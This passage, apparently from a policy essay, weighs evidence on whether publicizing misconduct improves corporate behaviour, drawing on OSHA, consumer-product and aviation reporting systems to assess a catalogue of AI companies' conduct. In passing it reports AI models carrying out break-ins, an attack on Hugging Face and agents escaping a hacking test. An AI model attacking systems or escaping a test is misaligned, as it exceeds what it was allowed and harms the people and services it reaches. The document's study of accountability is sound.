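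Publicity worked only where someone could put pressure on the company. Johnson found that a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at each later inspection in counties where unions were relatively strong, but found no improvement where they were weak. Customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

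Other studies suggest that publicity matters but that its effect varies. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter's *When the local newspaper leaves town* (2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities of publicly traded companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. But Baker's *Name and Shame* found no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment after the US Department of Education began listing the colleges with the highest prices and steepest price increases in 2011.

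A catalogue of AI companies' conduct could have less effect than OSHA's press releases because it contains many disputed allegations, while OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found and fined. Installing a missing workplace guardrail also costs much less than testing a model for another two months. On the other hand, publicity could have more effect on frontier developers because there are few of them and they watch one another closely. Their researchers can often find work at a competitor, which may give them some of the bargaining power that unions gave other workers, but this is a guess.

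A government can also stop publishing. The Trump administration ended OSHA's press-release policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

### A blocked report and a trillion dollars in penalties

In 2008 Congress ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to publish an online database of harm linked to consumer products. The Commission sends each report to the manufacturer, which can object that it is materially inaccurate. If the Commission agrees, it must correct the report or leave it out. Otherwise it must publish the report within twenty business days of receiving it, so an objection alone cannot delay publication.

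The first legal challenge to the database concerned a local government agency's report attributing an infant's death to a product. The manufacturer sued in 2011 as "Company Doe", and the trial court heard the whole case in secret. The judge found the report materially inaccurate and permanently barred the Commission from publishing it. Three consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. In April 2014 an appeals court ordered the entire file unsealed, ruling that a company's fear for its reputation did not justify hiding a case from the public. The Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2014) reproduces the opinion. The baby-products company Ergobaby then revealed that it was Company Doe, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2014).

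The case shows how hard a company may fight over a single entry, though Ergobaby won its challenge to the report's accuracy and so was not hiding proven misconduct. The case does not show whether the database makes products safer. The database receives about 6,600 reports a year, and many consumers have never heard of it, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

Violation Tracker, a much larger record run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, lists penalties from regulators and courts. Good Jobs First reported that by 2024 the tracker covered more than 600,000 cases and over $1 trillion in fines and settlements since 2000. Yearly payouts had grown from about $7 billion to more than $50 billion. Regulators may have become stricter, so this growth doesn't prove that conduct got worse, but it doesn't suggest that public records had solved the problem either. *Corporate Crime and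 Punishment* found that repeat offending by public companies was also rising, and that repeat offenders paid smaller fines relative to their size than other offenders did.

Violation Tracker leaves out penalties below $5,000 and cases with no financial penalty, according to Good Jobs First's *User Guide*. A developer that broke its safety framework would therefore appear only if it was penalized at least $5,000. The database's consistent format still makes it useful for research, and Heese and colleagues used it to study newspaper closures. A conduct catalogue with dated, consistent entries could eventually help researchers test whether publicity also changes how AI companies behave.

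### The case for reporting without blame

Publicity may also lead companies to hide their mistakes. In June 2026 McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, argued that fear of liability already discourages companies from recording AI incidents. Someone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and their lawyers would demand the company's own account of a harmful incident. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor thinks AI companies could face the same kind of claim.

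Many companies instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because systems for sharing security data already exist and there is less political resistance.

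In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that reporting incidents could invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, disagreed in the same article. She argued that a company that reports incidents and acts on them can show a court that it behaved reasonably.

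Both arguments can be right, because a report helps a company that fixed the problem and hurts one that knew about it and did nothing. Events in 2026 also support both. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their models' break-ins despite the legal risk, but California then sued OpenAI, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. Other companies may conclude that they should write less down.

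McGregor's advice to companies has a drawback for public accountability. If lawyers turn an incident into a list of engineering tasks, the faults may get fixed, but the documents may no longer show who knew about the danger and when, which are the most important facts for a conduct catalogue.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

McGregor wants AI companies to adopt aviation's principle that a first failure is a chance to learn. In the United States, this principle depends on legal protections. When a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller reports a mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, analysts may call for details before they remove the names. They add the report to a public database and send back a dated slip as proof of the report.

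The slip matters if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, learns of the mistake from another source. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, it may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or sign that the person was unfit for the job
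- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

Aviation divides reporting, enforcement and investigation between three bodies. NASA collects confidential reports and punishes nobody. The FAA enforces the rules and can penalise airlines publicly. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes reports that name the airline, but courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages.

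AI needs a similar separation, because few engineers would confide in an organisation that published accusations against their employers. In 2023, Shrishak proposed making reports of AI near misses voluntary, confidential and easy to file, and giving reporters limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would keep the records instead of a regulator. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues include the proposal in a collection on incident reporting.

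In the invented case of Ferrant, an engineer could confidentially report the 3 June near miss, in which a pharmacist caught a wrong dose. The catalogue would still record the early release on 12 May, using the company's own system card as its source. The confidential body would never pass the engineer's report to the catalogue, but Ferrant could not keep a fact out of the catalogue just by reporting it confidentially. The head of product chose to release the model early, so a rule like the FAA's would not protect that decision.

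Copying aviation's approach would leave two problems. The FAA's policy protects people from the regulator but not from lawsuits, so a similar policy for AI would not remove the liability McGregor describes. Also, with so few frontier developers, removing a company's name may not hide its identity. For example, a report that hundreds of AI agents had escaped from a hacking test could be about only a handful of companies.

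### What AI companies did after exposure

No study like Johnson's exists for AI companies, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Exposure is more likely to have caused a change in a company's behavior if the company acted quickly, said why it acted and had no other obvious reason to act.

| What became public | What followed | Was exposure the likely cause? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the terms within days | Very likely |
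| The same agreements | Anthropic said about two months later that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements | Likely |
| The Seoul tracker's grades, February 2025 | Ten months later, six of the sixteen original signatories were still missing from METR's list of companies with a framework | No visible effect on those six |
| xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card, July 2025 | A model card dated 20 August, then a card at the public launch of Grok Code Fast 1 | Possibly |
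| xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 above its own dishonesty limit, August 2025 | No known correction; a framework of June 2026 dropped the limit | No sign of improvement |
| The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, February 2026 | OpenAI denied a breach, and described a new monitoring system in August | Probably not; the Hugging Face attack is a likelier cause |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins within three days | Very likely |

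Anthropic's search is the closest parallel to Johnson's findings, because publicity about one company led another to check its own conduct. Anthropic had a clear reason to look and acted almost at once. But OpenAI had published the news itself, so the case is better evidence for the value of disclosure than for that of outside criticism.

The Grok 4 case is harder to judge because the model card had the same date as xAI's safety framework, which the company had been planning since February. xAI may have intended to publish both documents together regardless of what critics said.

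The dishonesty limit is a clearer case of criticism having no effect. xAI removed the limit, and although the criticism isn't known to have prompted the removal, it evidently didn't persuade the company to keep the limit.

OpenAI's disclosures in the summer of 2026 suggest that exposure can make a company disclose misconduct sooner. The company admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, which was already public, within a day of discovering it, but took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which the authorities there had not noticed. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on Hugging Face was more serious. Anthropic also disclosed its July break-ins promptly, although nobody outside the company had exposed them.

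In these cases, the changes that exposure most plausibly caused were fairly easy to make. Companies changed contracts, published documents and searched old records. None of the cases shows outside criticism alone making a company delay a model or add an expensive safeguard. OpenAI's restructuring had higher stakes. Its nonprofit kept control of the business after a long public campaign, but nobody can separate the effect of the publicity from that of the attorneys general's legal power. This resembles Johnson's finding about unions, because the attorneys general could act on what the critics published.

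Actions are better evidence of change than statements. OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53, for example, did not by itself change how the company tested its models.

The causal evidence for AI companies is very weak. Johnson's main comparison used about 21,600 inspections, while METR counted only twelve AI companies with safety frameworks. Companies often faced several pressures at once, including new laws, lawsuits, accidents and competition. The table includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it is not a representative sample. It may understate the effect of publicity, since nobody can see a breach that a company avoided for fear of exposure.

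A compiler could produce better evidence by publishing entries in random order, though only for minor lapses, since delaying news of a serious danger would be unethical. Suppose it found 20 system cards with missing information, published entries on ten chosen at random and waited three months before publishing the rest. If companies corrected seven of the published cases and two of the others, a gap at least that large in favour of publicity would occur only about 3.5% of the time if publication had no effect. A few companies would probably account for most of the cards, so the result would be less certain than that figure implies. If companies also corrected unpublished cases after seeing the published ones, as neighbouring workplaces did in Johnson's study, the comparison would understate the effect of publicity.
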